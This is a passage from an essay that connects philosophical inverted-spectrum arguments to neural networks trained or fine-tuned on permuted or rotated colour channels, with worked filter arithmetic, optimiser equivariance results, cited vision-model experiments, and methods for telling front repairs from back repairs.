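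Block's argument against representationalism still works despite many of these differences. He needs only one pair of experiences with the same quality and different contents, and seeing the noon sky on Earth and then on Inverted Earth will do, even if peppers look different at sunset. The traveller's brain doesn't have to stay exactly the same either. A person's eyes also change over fifty years on Earth, and hardly anybody thinks this makes the sky look yellow instead of blue. But Block can no longer say that the traveller notices nothing, and has to say instead that she notices many oddities but the sky doesn't look yellow to her.

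His argument against functionalism is more vulnerable, as Byrne's notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest. Functional roles also include what happens at sunset. If red things on Earth and green things on Inverted Earth affect her differently in some lights, the roles have not simply been swapped, and a functionalist can use the remaining difference to tell them apart.

Block (1999), in *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, makes another argument that needs neither Inverted Earth nor perfect inverting lenses. He holds that people of different ages, races or genders probably differ slightly in how colours look to them, and that these small shifts support some of the same conclusions as a full inversion. If he is right, the ordinary variation between people in which light looks purely green may be enough to support those conclusions.

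Imperfect lenses are a bigger problem for Harman, because his argument relied on nothing changing inside the traveller. If her visual system has spent fifty years adjusting to the lenses' errors, an internalist can grant that the sky now looks different to her and attribute the difference to changes in her brain.

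## What changes when a network is trained on permuted colour channels?

A programmer can swap the colour channels of an image exactly, whereas no lens could give the Inverted Earth traveller exactly what her bare eyes received on Earth. Suppose the programmer trains one vision network from scratch on ordinary photographs and another on the same photographs with red and blue exchanged in every pixel. The labels don't change, so a tomato is still labelled "tomato". With the usual training methods, the second network will be one that the first could equally well have become, except that the red and blue weights in its first layer are exchanged. Its activations from the first layer onward match those of that possible first network, so the distances between the activations for tomatoes, oranges and limes match too.

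The second network has received swapped colours since the start of its training, so it is more like Len, who has always had inverting corneas, than like the traveller, who got her lenses at fifteen.

### Moving the weights with the colours

Take a first-layer unit that has a single pixel as its input and three weights, one for each channel. Programmers call such a set of weights a filter. The filter (1, −1, 0) subtracts green from red. A tomato pixel of (200, 40, 30) gives a total of 200 − 40 = 160, and a grass pixel of (60, 150, 50) gives 60 − 150 = −90. (These are the totals before the unit replaces negative numbers with zero.)

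Swapping red and blue turns the tomato into (30, 40, 200) and the grass into (50, 150, 60). If the first and third weights are also swapped, the filter becomes (0, −1, 1), and the totals are again −40 + 200 = 160 for the tomato and −150 + 60 = −90 for the grass.

| Filter | Pictures | Tomato | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | ordinary | 160 | −90 |
| (0, −1, 1) | red and blue exchanged | 160 | −90 |
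| (1, −1, 0) | red and blue exchanged | −10 | −100 |

The last row shows what happens when a network that has already learned from ordinary pictures receives pictures with swapped colours, with its filter unchanged. Both totals are negative, so the unit's activation is zero for both tomatoes and grass, and it no longer helps to tell them apart.

The same reasoning works for any permutation and any number of units. Let *x* be the three numbers of a pixel, *P* the permutation, and *W* a table of the first-layer weights with one row for each unit. Then *Wx* is the list of the units' totals. *P*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *P*, so

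(*W P*⁻¹)(*P x*) = *W* (*P*⁻¹*P*) *x* = *W x*.

*W P*⁻¹ is *W* with its columns reordered. A network with these weights therefore computes the same totals for permuted pictures as the original does for ordinary ones. Later layers receive only the activations of earlier layers, so if their weights are the same in both networks, their activations and the final scores will be the same too.

Real filters usually cover a patch of pixels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels needs 27 weights, three for each pixel, and the permutation reorders each group of three in the same way. Most vision networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter at every place in the picture. The same reordering works at every place because the channel permutation is also the same everywhere.

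### Does training keep the match?

The algebra shows that every network for ordinary pictures has an exact counterpart for permuted ones, but not that training will produce it. To find out whether it will, we have to look at a single training step.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's errors are. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased. Gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. For a first-layer weight, the gradient is the product of the input it multiplies and an error signal, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if the unit's total increased.

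Suppose the two networks match before the step, and each receives its own version of the same photograph. Their activations, scores and labels are the same, so the loss and all the error signals are too. The inputs contain the same numbers in a different order, so the first-layer gradients are also the same numbers, reordered in the same way.

For example, suppose the photograph is the tomato pixel, the error signal is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. Training subtracts 0.001 × (200, 40, 30) from the ordinary filter, which changes from (1, −1, 0) to (0.8, −1.04, −0.03). It subtracts 0.001 × (30, 40, 200) from the counterpart, which changes from (0, −1, 1) to (−0.03, −1.04, 0.8). The counterpart is still the ordinary filter with its first and third weights exchanged, so both now give 117.5 for the tomato and −109.5 for the grass.

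The later layers receive identical inputs and error signals, so their weights change identically. If the networks match before a training step, they therefore match after it, so networks that match at the start will match throughout training. Programmers normally add up the gradients from a batch of pictures before changing the weights, which makes no difference as long as both networks get the same pictures in the same order.

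### Random starting weights

So far, the second network has started with a reordered copy of the first network's weights. In practice, programmers training from scratch usually draw every weight in a layer independently from the same random distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero. No channel order therefore has an advantage before training begins. For example, the starting filter (0.02, −0.05, 0.01) is exactly as likely as (0.01, −0.05, 0.02).

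Training on permuted pictures therefore produces the same networks, with the same probabilities, as training on ordinary pictures, except that the first-layer weights are in a different order. If 3% of ordinary runs end in a network that confuses tomatoes with red peppers, then 3% of permuted runs end in a network that confuses the two in permuted pictures.

Two individual runs can still differ. If a programmer uses the same random starting weights for both networks without reordering them, the permuted run corresponds to an ordinary run that began with different weights, so the two networks will differ about as much as two ordinary networks with different random starts. To see the match directly, she has to reorder the starting weights. Otherwise she should compare averages over many runs.

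### Published proofs

Researchers call this property of training *equivariance*. A training method is equivariant under a change to the data if changing the data and then training gives the same result as training first and then making the corresponding change to the network. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that training is equivariant if three conditions hold, which correspond to the steps above. Some change to the weights must cancel the change to the input, every training step must preserve this match, and that change to the weights must leave the distribution of starting weights the same. They illustrate this with two people who solve the same problem by gradient descent but describe the data in different coordinates. If both start from the same function, they reach the same solution, each in their own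 coordinates.

Li and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit has a separate weight for every number in the picture. Such a network would learn just as well if someone scrambled the 3,072 numbers in every small colour picture in the same way, mixing up pixels as well as channels. It therefore can't be benefiting from the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, which they used to explain why fully connected networks need more examples. In one of their tests, networks had to decide whether a picture's first channel was stronger overall than its second (roughly, whether it was more red than green), and convolutional networks did consistently better. A convolutional network is not equivariant under scrambling of the pixels, but it is equivariant under reordering of the channels, because each filter has its own weight for each channel.

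Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) give a more general version in *On the non-universality of deep learning*. It allows any later layers, provided that the input enters the network only through the first layer and that layer's weights are drawn independently from one distribution. They also warn against confusing an equivariant training method with an equivariant network. An equivariant network would respond to permuted pictures in a correspondingly permuted way with its weights unchanged. Ordinary vision networks do not, as the last row of the table of filters shows. Their training is equivariant, but once trained, they work properly only with the channel order they were trained on.

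DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, proved the same for gradient descent when the data are rotated, and they note that the result extends to convolutional networks. Their proof also covers momentum, a common variant of gradient descent in which each step depends partly on earlier ones.

Many programmers use an algorithm called Adam instead of plain gradient descent. For every weight, Adam stores a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients can move as fast as weights with large ones. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), a theoretical paper about how networks learn a form of arithmetic, shows that a network trained on permuted inputs still matches one trained on the original inputs after each Adam step, because reordering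 the inputs reorders the gradients, their squares and both averages in the same way.

### What breaks the match

The proof fails if some fixed part of the set-up treats the channels differently from one another and isn't permuted with them. The most obvious case is a pretrained network, which programmers often start from to save time. It has already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so its first-layer weights suit one order of the channels. Reordering those weights to match the permuted channels before training would fix this.

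Normalisation is easier to overlook. Before a picture enters the network, software usually subtracts a typical value from each channel and divides by the channel's typical spread. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, common typical values for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and common spreads are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The tomato's red value of 200 becomes (0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 1.31. If the programmer swaps red and blue but leaves the constants in place, the software applies blue's constants to the same 200 and produces 1.68. She can avoid this by reordering the constants or calculating new ones from the permuted pictures. The mistake may barely affect accuracy, since training can adjust the first layer to a small shift and stretch of its inputs, but the network trained on permuted channels no longer matches the ordinary one exactly.

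Programmers also often turn some of the training pictures grey at random, to make the network rely less on colour. The usual formula for the grey value is

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue,

because human eyes are most sensitive to green light and least sensitive to blue. It gives the ordinary tomato a grey of 87 and the permuted one a grey of 55, while the grass barely changes, from 112 to 110. The permuted network therefore learns from grey pictures in which tomatoes are much darker than they should be, and no reordering of its weights can correct this. A plain average of the three channels would give the tomato 90 in both cases.

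File formats cause a similar problem. A JPEG file normally stores one number for a pixel's brightness and two for its colour, often with the colour in less detail. Exchanging red and blue before saving a picture as a JPEG changes which details the compression blurs. Exchanging them after opening the file avoids this. Some networks take the brightness and colour numbers directly as input. For these, exchanging red and blue is not a permutation of the inputs, because it changes the brightness. Reordering the three stored numbers would be stranger still, since it could put a pixel's brightness where one of its colour numbers belongs.

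Even when all these conditions hold, the two runs are guaranteed to match exactly only in exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and that tiny difference can grow during training.

### The six permutations

Unlike the Natural Colour System's hue circle, a screen's has six main hues spaced a sixth of a turn apart: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Cyan is an equal mixture of green and blue light, and magenta an equal mixture of red and blue. The table shows the effect of each permutation on the tomato and four pure screen colours.

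| New order of the channels | Tomato | Red becomes | Yellow becomes | Green becomes | Blue becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue | (200, 40, 30) | red | yellow | green | blue |
| green, red, blue | (40, 200, 30) | green | yellow | red | blue |
| blue, green, red | (30, 40, 200) | blue | cyan | green | red |
| red, blue, green | (200, 30, 40) | red | magenta | blue | green |
| green, blue, red | (40, 30, 200) | blue | magenta | red | green |
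| blue, red, green | (30, 200, 40) | green | cyan | blue | red |

The permutation in the first row changes nothing. Swapping two channels reflects the hue circle and leaves two opposite hues in place, such as yellow and blue in the second row. Shifting all three channels by one place rotates the circle by a third of a turn, in one direction or the other. Grush and his colleague lived with the change in the fifth row while wearing their goggles.

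None of the six permutations is the inversion on Block's planet, since none exchanges yellow with blue. A more flexible linear map doesn't quite help either. It makes each new channel a weighted sum of the old ones, so it sends a mixture of two lights to the mixture of their new versions. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so a linear map that swaps red and green must send yellow to green plus red, which is still yellow.

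### The nearest map to Block's planet

A workable compromise is to reverse two differences in every pixel, red minus green and a rough measure of yellow against blue (red plus green minus twice blue), and to keep the sum of the three channels. Only one linear map does all this:

*C* = (2/3)*J* − *I*.

*J* is a 3 by 3 table of ones, and *I* is the table that leaves every pixel unchanged. The map subtracts each of a pixel's three numbers from twice their average to get the new number. It keeps greys the same and turns the hue circle halfway round, and applying it twice restores the original picture.

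Yellow and blue swap, as on Block's planet, but red becomes cyan instead of green, because pure screen red counts as partly yellow on the rough measure and its reverse is therefore partly blue. The grass pixel (60, 150, 50) becomes about (113, 23, 123), which is purple, whereas Block's grass is red. A colour and its new version always add up to a grey, so they are complementary in the CIE's sense, unlike the opponent colours that Block exchanges.

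The map can also produce values outside a camera's range. The tomato becomes (−20, 140, 150), but no camera can record a negative amount of light. On a scale from 0 to 1, pure red is (1, 0, 0), with an average of 1/3, and becomes (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If software replaced negative values with zero, some slightly different reds would become the same colour, and no change to the network's weights could separate them again.

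The programmer can easily avoid this by first moving every pixel halfway towards the grey with the same average. The map then always gives legal values, because each new number is the average of the other two original numbers. The tomato fades to (145, 65, 60), and its inverted version is (35, 115, 120). So a pale version of the inversion is possible in ordinary picture files, provided that both networks learn from faded pictures.

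The problem with vivid colours has the same source as Broackes's objection to Block. Pure screen yellow is lighter than pure blue, so a map that keeps lightness fixed can't swap them at full strength. A photographic negative avoids this problem by subtracting every channel value from 255. The tomato becomes (55, 215, 225), a valid cyan, but black and white also swap. Also swapping the red and green channels of the negative reverses yellow against blue and black against white but leaves red minus green unchanged. These two changes, and swapping red and green alone, correspond closely to the three inversions that Palmer found for human colour space.

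### Gradient descent respects the half-turn, but Adam doesn't

Any reversible linear change to the pixels can be cancelled by changing the first-layer weights. Gradient descent keeps the two changes matched during training only if the pixel change preserves all lengths and angles, as rotations and reflections do. Doubling all the red values, for example, does not. The matching red weight is half as large, so each step should change it by half as much. But the gradient is proportional to the input, so it is twice as large, and the step is four times as large as it should be.

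The map *C* passes this test because it is a half-turn rotation about the line of greys. The old filter (1, −1, 0) has the counterpart (−1, 1, 0), which gives 160 for the inverted tomato and −90 for the inverted grass, as before. With the same error signal and learning rate as the earlier example, the counterpart becomes (−0.98, 0.86, −0.15). Applying *C* to the updated old filter (0.8, −1.04, −0.03) gives the same result.

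The choice of starting weights matters more for a rotation than for a permutation. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with the same width for each weight, the probability of a filter depends only on the sum of its squared weights. A rotation doesn't change that sum, so a filter and its rotated version are equally likely. Some programmers instead draw the weights evenly from a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. A filter can then start as (1, −1, −1) but not as its rotated version, (−5/3, 1/3, 1/3).

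Adam breaks the match for a different reason. On its first step, the stored average of squares for each weight is the square of that weight's gradient. Dividing the gradient by the root of this average leaves only its sign, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate. For the ordinary tomato the gradient is (200, 40, 30), and all three weights go down by 0.001. The counterpart's weights should also all go down by 0.001, since *C* leaves three equal numbers unchanged. But its gradient is (−20, 140, 150), so its red weight goes up. After one step, the two filters no longer match, giving the tomato 159.73 and 159.69.

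*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) traces the failure to this division, which Adam does separately for each weight. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam respects a rotation or reflection, whatever the gradients, only if that transformation at most reorders the numbers and changes some of their signs. *C* doesn't meet this condition because it mixes all three channels. Taking a photographic negative meets it if the programmer first subtracts 127.5 from every channel, since it then only changes signs.

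Li and colleagues list the training choices that go with each kind of symmetry. For the present cases, they come to this:

| Part of training | Works for any channel permutation | Also works for the half-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | independent draws from one distribution | independent draws from one Gaussian centred on zero |
| Algorithm | gradient descent, momentum, Adam | gradient descent, momentum |
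| Penalty on large weights | sum of absolute values or of squares | sum of squares |

In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) rotated the whole set of weights of the language model GPT-2 and trained it with Adam. It learned much more slowly than it did without the rotation. DePavia and colleagues used a simple two-dimensional task from earlier work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues, in which Adam normally learns a curved boundary between two groups of points. When they rotated the points by less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary, which fit worse.

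In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), Singh compared copies of a language-processing network that differed only by an internal rotation, so they initially computed exactly the same thing. The copies continued to match when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant combinations of weights differed by 56%.

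None of these experiments rotated the colours of pictures. The half-turn mixes only three numbers at a time and directly affects only the first layer, so its effect on a vision network might be much smaller. A programmer who wants an exact machine version of Block's inversion should still avoid Adam and use gradient descent, Gaussian starting weights and faded pictures. For the six channel permutations, she can use either algorithm and doesn't need to fade the pictures.

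## What happens when an already trained network gets swapped colours?

When a network has been trained on ordinary photographs, its weights are fitted to the original order of the colour channels. If the channels are then swapped, the network is more like Abe, who has just put in inverting lenses and now sees a red cube as green, than like a network trained from scratch on swapped channels. How much the swap harms its performance depends on how much it relied on colour.

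### Yellow buses

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested VGG16, a sixteen-layer network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They rotated the three colour channels by one place in each direction, which turns yellow into magenta or cyan. VGG16 had correctly labelled 42 pictures of school buses and 21 of minivans before the swaps. Afterwards, an average of only 8.3% of the school buses (3.5 pictures) kept the right label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans.

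American school buses are almost all yellow, while minivans come in many colours. Wagner and colleagues had already found signs of this difference with a method that removes as much of a picture as possible without changing its label. The method reduced minivans mostly to edges and buses mostly to yellow. For 80 of the 1,000 categories, at least three-quarters of the pictures lost their correct label after the swap.

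The arithmetic of filters explains why accuracy falls so little for some categories. The filter (1, 1, 1) adds up the three channels, so it gives the same total in any order. A filter that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's detects edges in the same way, whatever their hue. Only filters that weight the channels differently, such as (1, −1, 0), give different outputs after the swap. A network can therefore still label minivans correctly when many of its activations have changed, so accuracy is a poor measure of the swap's effect on those activations.

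### Familiar things in unfamiliar colours

Most recent tests of this kind use vision-language models, which join a vision network to a language model and answer questions about a picture in words. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of them on 493 pictures, with questions whose answers don't depend on colour. They made up to nine recoloured versions of each picture by turning the hues a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way round the colour circle, in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest area irrelevant to the question.

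A model passed a picture if it answered correctly for the original and every recoloured version. LLaVA-OV, with half a billion weights, passed 38.7% of the pictures, and a version of InternVL2.5 with 26 billion passed 83.0%. This test is strict, and some failures may be due to wrong answers on the original pictures.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested whether models correctly report an unfamiliar colour. They used an image generator to recolour six kinds of animal, so that a flamingo might be green or a frog pink, and had the models pick each animal's colour from a list of six. When the animals had their natural colours, most of the larger models were right more than 95% of the time. For the recoloured animals, putting sixteen solved examples before the question raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL by 15.3 percentage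 points in its version with 32 billion weights, and by 18.9 points in its version with 235 billion. Without the examples, the two versions must therefore have got at least 15.3% and 18.9% of the recoloured animals wrong.

The examples didn't change any weights, so they can't have created a new green-detector. The information about the green feathers was presumably available inside the model all along, but the model answered with the usual colour of flamingos. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) provides similar evidence. It asks models about 469 recoloured pictures from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), such as a blue strawberry. Each question asks either what colour the object in the picture is or what colour such things usually are. The analysis covers only pictures for which a model gets both answers right, and at least in those cases, both colours can affect what the model says.

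Recent models still make many mistakes on unusual pictures. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest closed model answered only about 60% of their questions about counter-intuitive pictures correctly, compared with 96.04% for people. Colour is only one of six things they ask about, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to colour.

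### Two ways to repair the network

Suppose a programmer swaps red and blue in every picture, then continues training the trained network on the swapped pictures with the correct labels. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, can restore the network's accuracy in two very different ways.

In a front repair, training exchanges the red and blue weights in the first layer. A swapped tomato then produces the same first-layer totals as an ordinary tomato did before, so the later layers return to their old states. In a back repair, the early layers stay as they were. The swapped tomato produces the same state in the middle layers that a blue tomato would have produced before, and the last layer learns to label that state "tomato". The back repair resembles Block's story of the overnight inversion, in which a woman learns to call strawberries red although they look to her the way limes used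 to.

A back repair can use only the differences that the early layers preserve. For example, the unit with the filter (1, −1, 0) has an activation of zero for both swapped tomatoes and swapped grass. Other units may still respond differently to the two, but if none do, changing the last layer cannot separate them.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, proved a general version of this for simple two-layer networks. They assumed that the network was perfect on the old data and that a reversible linear change, such as a channel permutation, had altered the inputs but not the labels. Changing only the first layer can then always make the network perfect again, but changing only the last layer sometimes can't. They also proved that if all the correct outputs are multiplied by a constant instead, changing only the last layer can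 always correct the network, but changing only the first layer sometimes can't.

The half-turn of hue in *ColorBench* is reversible but not linear. It subtracts each of a pixel's three numbers from the sum of the largest and smallest, so the tomato's (200, 40, 30) becomes (30, 190, 200), and vivid yellow and blue swap. The results always stay within a camera's range. Because the largest and smallest numbers vary from pixel to pixel, no single reordering or mixing of the first-layer weights can undo the change for every colour. Later layers would have to do at least part of the correction.

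### Which layers should change?

Lee and colleagues also tested their idea on real networks. They took a network with three blocks of layers and a last layer, already trained to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They fine-tuned it on a small number of pictures corrupted by blur and similar faults, changing either all the layers or only one block. In a separate test, they kept the pictures unchanged and reversed the numbering of the categories, so that category 0 became category 9 and so on.

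| Change to the data | Accuracy without fine-tuning | All layers fine-tuned | Best single part fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first block) |
| Reversed numbering | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (last layer) |

Changing fewer weights works better when there are only a few new pictures, because training can fit their accidental features and lose something useful that the network had already learned. Keeping most of the layers fixed protects what is still correct. The advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the number of new pictures grew.

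Another of their experiments more closely resembles a damaged front end. They added random noise to the weights of a trained network's first block, then fine-tuned different parts of the network on clean pictures. Accuracy reached 92.5% when they tuned the first block and 87.8% when they tuned all the layers. Tuning only the last layer left it at 33.7%, which suggests that adjusting the end of a network can work very poorly when the damage is near the start.

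A trained network can sometimes adapt without labels. In one test on corrupted pictures, the network adjusted its weights to make its own predictions more definite. Its accuracy was 67.8% before this adjustment, 75.5% when only the first two layers could change, and 69.7% when all of them could. On a larger collection of pictures, accuracy started at 46.5%, rose to 49.0% when only the first block could change, and fell to 1.8% when the whole network could.

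Other work mostly supports adjusting the early layers to correct for a change in the input. *Seq-to-Final* (2024) counts a change to a single colour channel as one that layers near the input can usually fix. In *Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy* (2025), tuning only early filters compensated for differences in contrast, lighting and optics between microscopes, while the later layers kept their representation of the cells. The system in *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) generates new weights to suit new data, and it mainly altered the lowest layers when the input changed. In *LeanTTA* (2025), leaving out the early layers reduced the benefit of adaptation. However, *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) found that the middle layers of ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, were the most sensitive to changes in the data. The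 most sensitive layers are not necessarily the best place to correct a change, but the result is a reason not to assume that every network behaves like the one Lee and colleagues used.

None of these results involves permuted channels. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a trained network on permuted channels and then checked which part of the network adapted. However, *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) describes training networks from scratch on permuted channels to find programming errors. If reordering the channels in both the training and test pictures changes the results a great deal, the program probably contains an error.

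The experimenters trained four kinds of vision network on all six channel orders and reported little variation in the test loss. The standard deviation between the six runs, at the point in training where they differed most, ranged from 0.1 to 4.8, depending on the network and the pictures. The 4.8 comes from the worst moment of one experiment, though it is large compared with the loss of about 2.3 from guessing evenly among ten categories. The experimenters did not reorder the starting weights to match the channels, so the runs would have differed somewhat anyway. Comparing the spread with that of six ordinary runs from different random starts would have tested the effect of channel order better than looking at the size of the spread alone.

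The missing fine-tuning experiment would be easy to run. A programmer could swap red and blue, let all the layers change, and inspect the result. For comparison, she could freeze the network and train only nine new weights and three constants in front of it, which are enough to restore the channel order and correct the normalisation. When all the layers are free to change, the evidence from corrupted pictures makes a repair near the input more likely, but the adjustment wouldn't be small, since the filter (1, −1, 0) would have to become (0, −1, 1). With few pictures and a low learning rate, training might stop partway or make the network rely less on colour.

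### How to tell which repair took place

If the programmer has changed only a few layers, she can compare activations directly. She shows the old network an ordinary red chip and an ordinary blue one, then shows the fine-tuned network a swapped red chip and checks whether its activations in a middle layer match the old network's for red or for blue. This is harder if training has altered every layer, because a unit that used to respond to red may now do something else.

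Distances between states are more useful in that case. The programmer measures how far apart the activations are for every pair of chips and puts the results in a table. *Representational similarity analysis* compares two such tables entry by entry, matching the chips by name. This shows, for example, whether red and green are about as far apart in one network as in the other, even if the units of the two networks don't correspond.

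This invented example swaps the red and blue channels of four colour chips, which leaves the green and magenta chips unchanged. Each chip is named for its colour before the swap.

| Pair of chips | Distance in the old network | After a front repair | After a back repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and green | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| red and blue | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| red and magenta | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| green and blue | 7 | 7 | 9 |
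| green and magenta | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| blue and magenta | 6 | 6 | 5 |

After the front repair, every entry matches the old one, so the correlation between the columns is 1. After the back repair, red produces the state that blue used to produce, and vice versa. The distance from red to green is now 7, which was the distance from blue to green. The correlation is still 0.71, so a researcher who expected some noise might easily take it for a rough match and miss the exchange.

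*Gromov–Wasserstein alignment* avoids this by withholding the names. It looks for the way of pairing the chips in one table with those in the other that makes the distances agree best. In symbols, it minimises

Σ (*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*k*, *l*))² × *T*(*i*, *k*) × *T*(*j*, *l*),

where *D* and *D*′ are the two tables of distances and *T*(*i*, *k*) is the extent to which the method pairs chip *i* in the first with chip *k* in the second. The sum runs over all choices of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

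Four chips allow only 24 complete pairings, so we can try them all. For the back repair, pairing each chip with its namesake gives squared differences that add up to 10, counting each pair of chips once. Pairing the new red with the old blue, and the new blue with the old red, reduces the total to 0. No other pairing does this, because all six distances are different. For the front repair, the only perfect pairing matches red with red. So the method can reveal the exchange if the researcher checks which chips it paired as well as how closely the tables fit. Both repairs fit perfectly because they preserve the bare pattern and differ only in which chip occupies each place.

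If all six distances were the same, all 24 pairings would fit equally well and the method couldn't distinguish the repairs. A network that had stopped using colour would be easy to recognise, because all its distances would have shrunk.

In *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?* (2025), Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied Gromov–Wasserstein alignment to people's judgements of how similar 93 colours looked. They made separate tables for groups of participants and aligned the tables without using colour names. Between groups with typical colour vision, the method paired the colours correctly. It could not correctly align colour-blind participants' table with that of people with typical vision. This is evidence against a large exchange of colours between the typical groups, because human colour space is asymmetrical enough that the alignment would reveal one. But group tables could hide a few unusual individuals,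 and the method couldn't detect an Invert whose similarity judgements were exactly the same as Nonvert's.

### Different codes, same behaviour

*Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo, 2023) gives a reason to be cautious if the programmer hopes to avoid all this by testing the network from the outside, as psychologists test people.

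In the 1950s, Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich showed an observer a light of a single wavelength and had the observer add a second light until one hue disappeared. Adding green light to an orange light, for example, removes the reddish look. Plotting the amount of cancelling light needed at each wavelength gives two curves, one for red against green and one for yellow against blue. Vision scientists usually take these curves as measurements of an opponent code in the brain, with one signal for each pair of opposite hues.

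Vila-Tomás and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks whose output is the same three numbers as their input. One network used the red, green and blue values of a digital picture, another used the responses of the eye's three kinds of receptor, and another used opponent values. A program adjusted four cancelling lights until each mixture came as close as possible to grey. All the networks produced curves much like the human ones, although only one had an opponent code. With other cancelling lights, the curves became less and less like the human ones.

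Cancelling a hue amounts to describing one light in terms of the others. The resulting curves depend on the receptors and the chosen lights, and they don't reveal how the system codes colour afterwards, just as giving a ship's position in miles north and east of the harbour doesn't reveal how the ship's computer stores it. The brain may still have an opponent code, but this experiment is poor evidence for one.

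The same caution applies to a fine-tuned classifier. Either the front or the back repair, if it succeeds completely, gives every tomato the right label, so someone who sees only the labels can't tell which repair took place.

### A simulation of inverted qualities

Hebishima, Arakaki and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical definition of public language, and modeling of will and consciousness*, claimed to show that inverted qualities are possible in a network. Their network had three inputs, two layers of 50 units and three outputs, with 2,903 weights and constants in all. They trained it on five colours: red, green, blue, white and black. They trained one version to output the colour it was given, and another to output green for red, red for green and orange for blue, with white and black unchanged.

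After this second training, pure red produced the output (29, 238, 70), which is green on a screen. Hebishima and colleagues treat this output as the quality the network has when the input is red. They conclude that two observers could have different qualities even if their networks differ only in their weights.

The outputs are green only because the experimenters chose green as the target and read the three numbers in the order red, green and blue. If they had connected the same trained network to a screen with the first two outputs swapped, a red input would have produced red. Nothing inside the network would have changed, so we can't infer from the colour on the screen what quality the network has, or whether it has one.

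The simulation also differs from the inverted spectrum because its two networks give different answers to the same input, whereas Nonvert and Invert give the same answers even though their inner states differ. Hebishima and colleagues say that both observers would call a sunset "red", but their networks have no stage that produces colour words. The colours also don't really change places, because blue produces orange but none of the five colours produces blue.

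They also compared the weights of the two trained networks and found similar ranges. This is weak evidence about whether the inner states are alike, because two networks with similar ranges of weights can compute very different things. Also, reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the outputs. A better model of Nonvert and Invert would be a pair of classifiers that give every picture the same label, one with a front repair and one with a back repair.

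## Which account of quality does the permuted network support?

A network trained from scratch on permuted pictures ends up with the same pattern of inner states as an ordinary one, apart from the differences that any two runs would show. Whether it also tracks the same colours depends on what was in front of the camera, which can't be determined from the pictures. A tomato that looks blue in a picture could be a red tomato photographed by a camera with swapped colour channels, or a blue tomato photographed by an ordinary camera.

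### Four arrangements

Let *P* be the exchange of red and blue, and let *x* be the ordinary tomato pixel, (200, 40, 30). *P x* is then (30, 40, 200). There are four ways to combine the tomato and the camera:

- An ordinary camera in front of a red tomato gives *x*.
- A camera with its red and blue wires crossed gives *P x* for the same tomato. This is a sensor swap.
- An ordinary camera in front of a blue tomato, in a recoloured world, also gives *P x*.
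- A crossed camera in front of a blue tomato gives *P*(*P x*), which is *x* again. This is Inverted Earth for red and blue.

For the match to hold at sunset as well as at noon, the light has to change colour too. Nobody can do this to a real town, but a programmer can do it in computer graphics. A simple graphics program calculates each pixel by multiplying the light by the share the surface reflects, separately for each channel. If a tomato reflects (0.80, 0.16, 0.12) and the evening light is (250, 150, 100), the pixel is (200, 24, 12). Exchanging red and blue in both the surface and the light gives (12, 24, 200), which is *P* applied to the original pixel. The same holds for light that bounces off several objects, because each bounce is another multiplication. A programmer can therefore render an ordinary town through a crossed camera and a recoloured town through an ordinary one, and the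 two sets of images will have identical pixel values.

### What each theory implies

In the original network, a red tomato produces state *r*, and a blue tomato would produce state *b*. In other networks, *r* and *b* are the states with the same places in the pattern. "Reddish" and "bluish" are the qualities, if any, that go with *r* and *b* in the original network.

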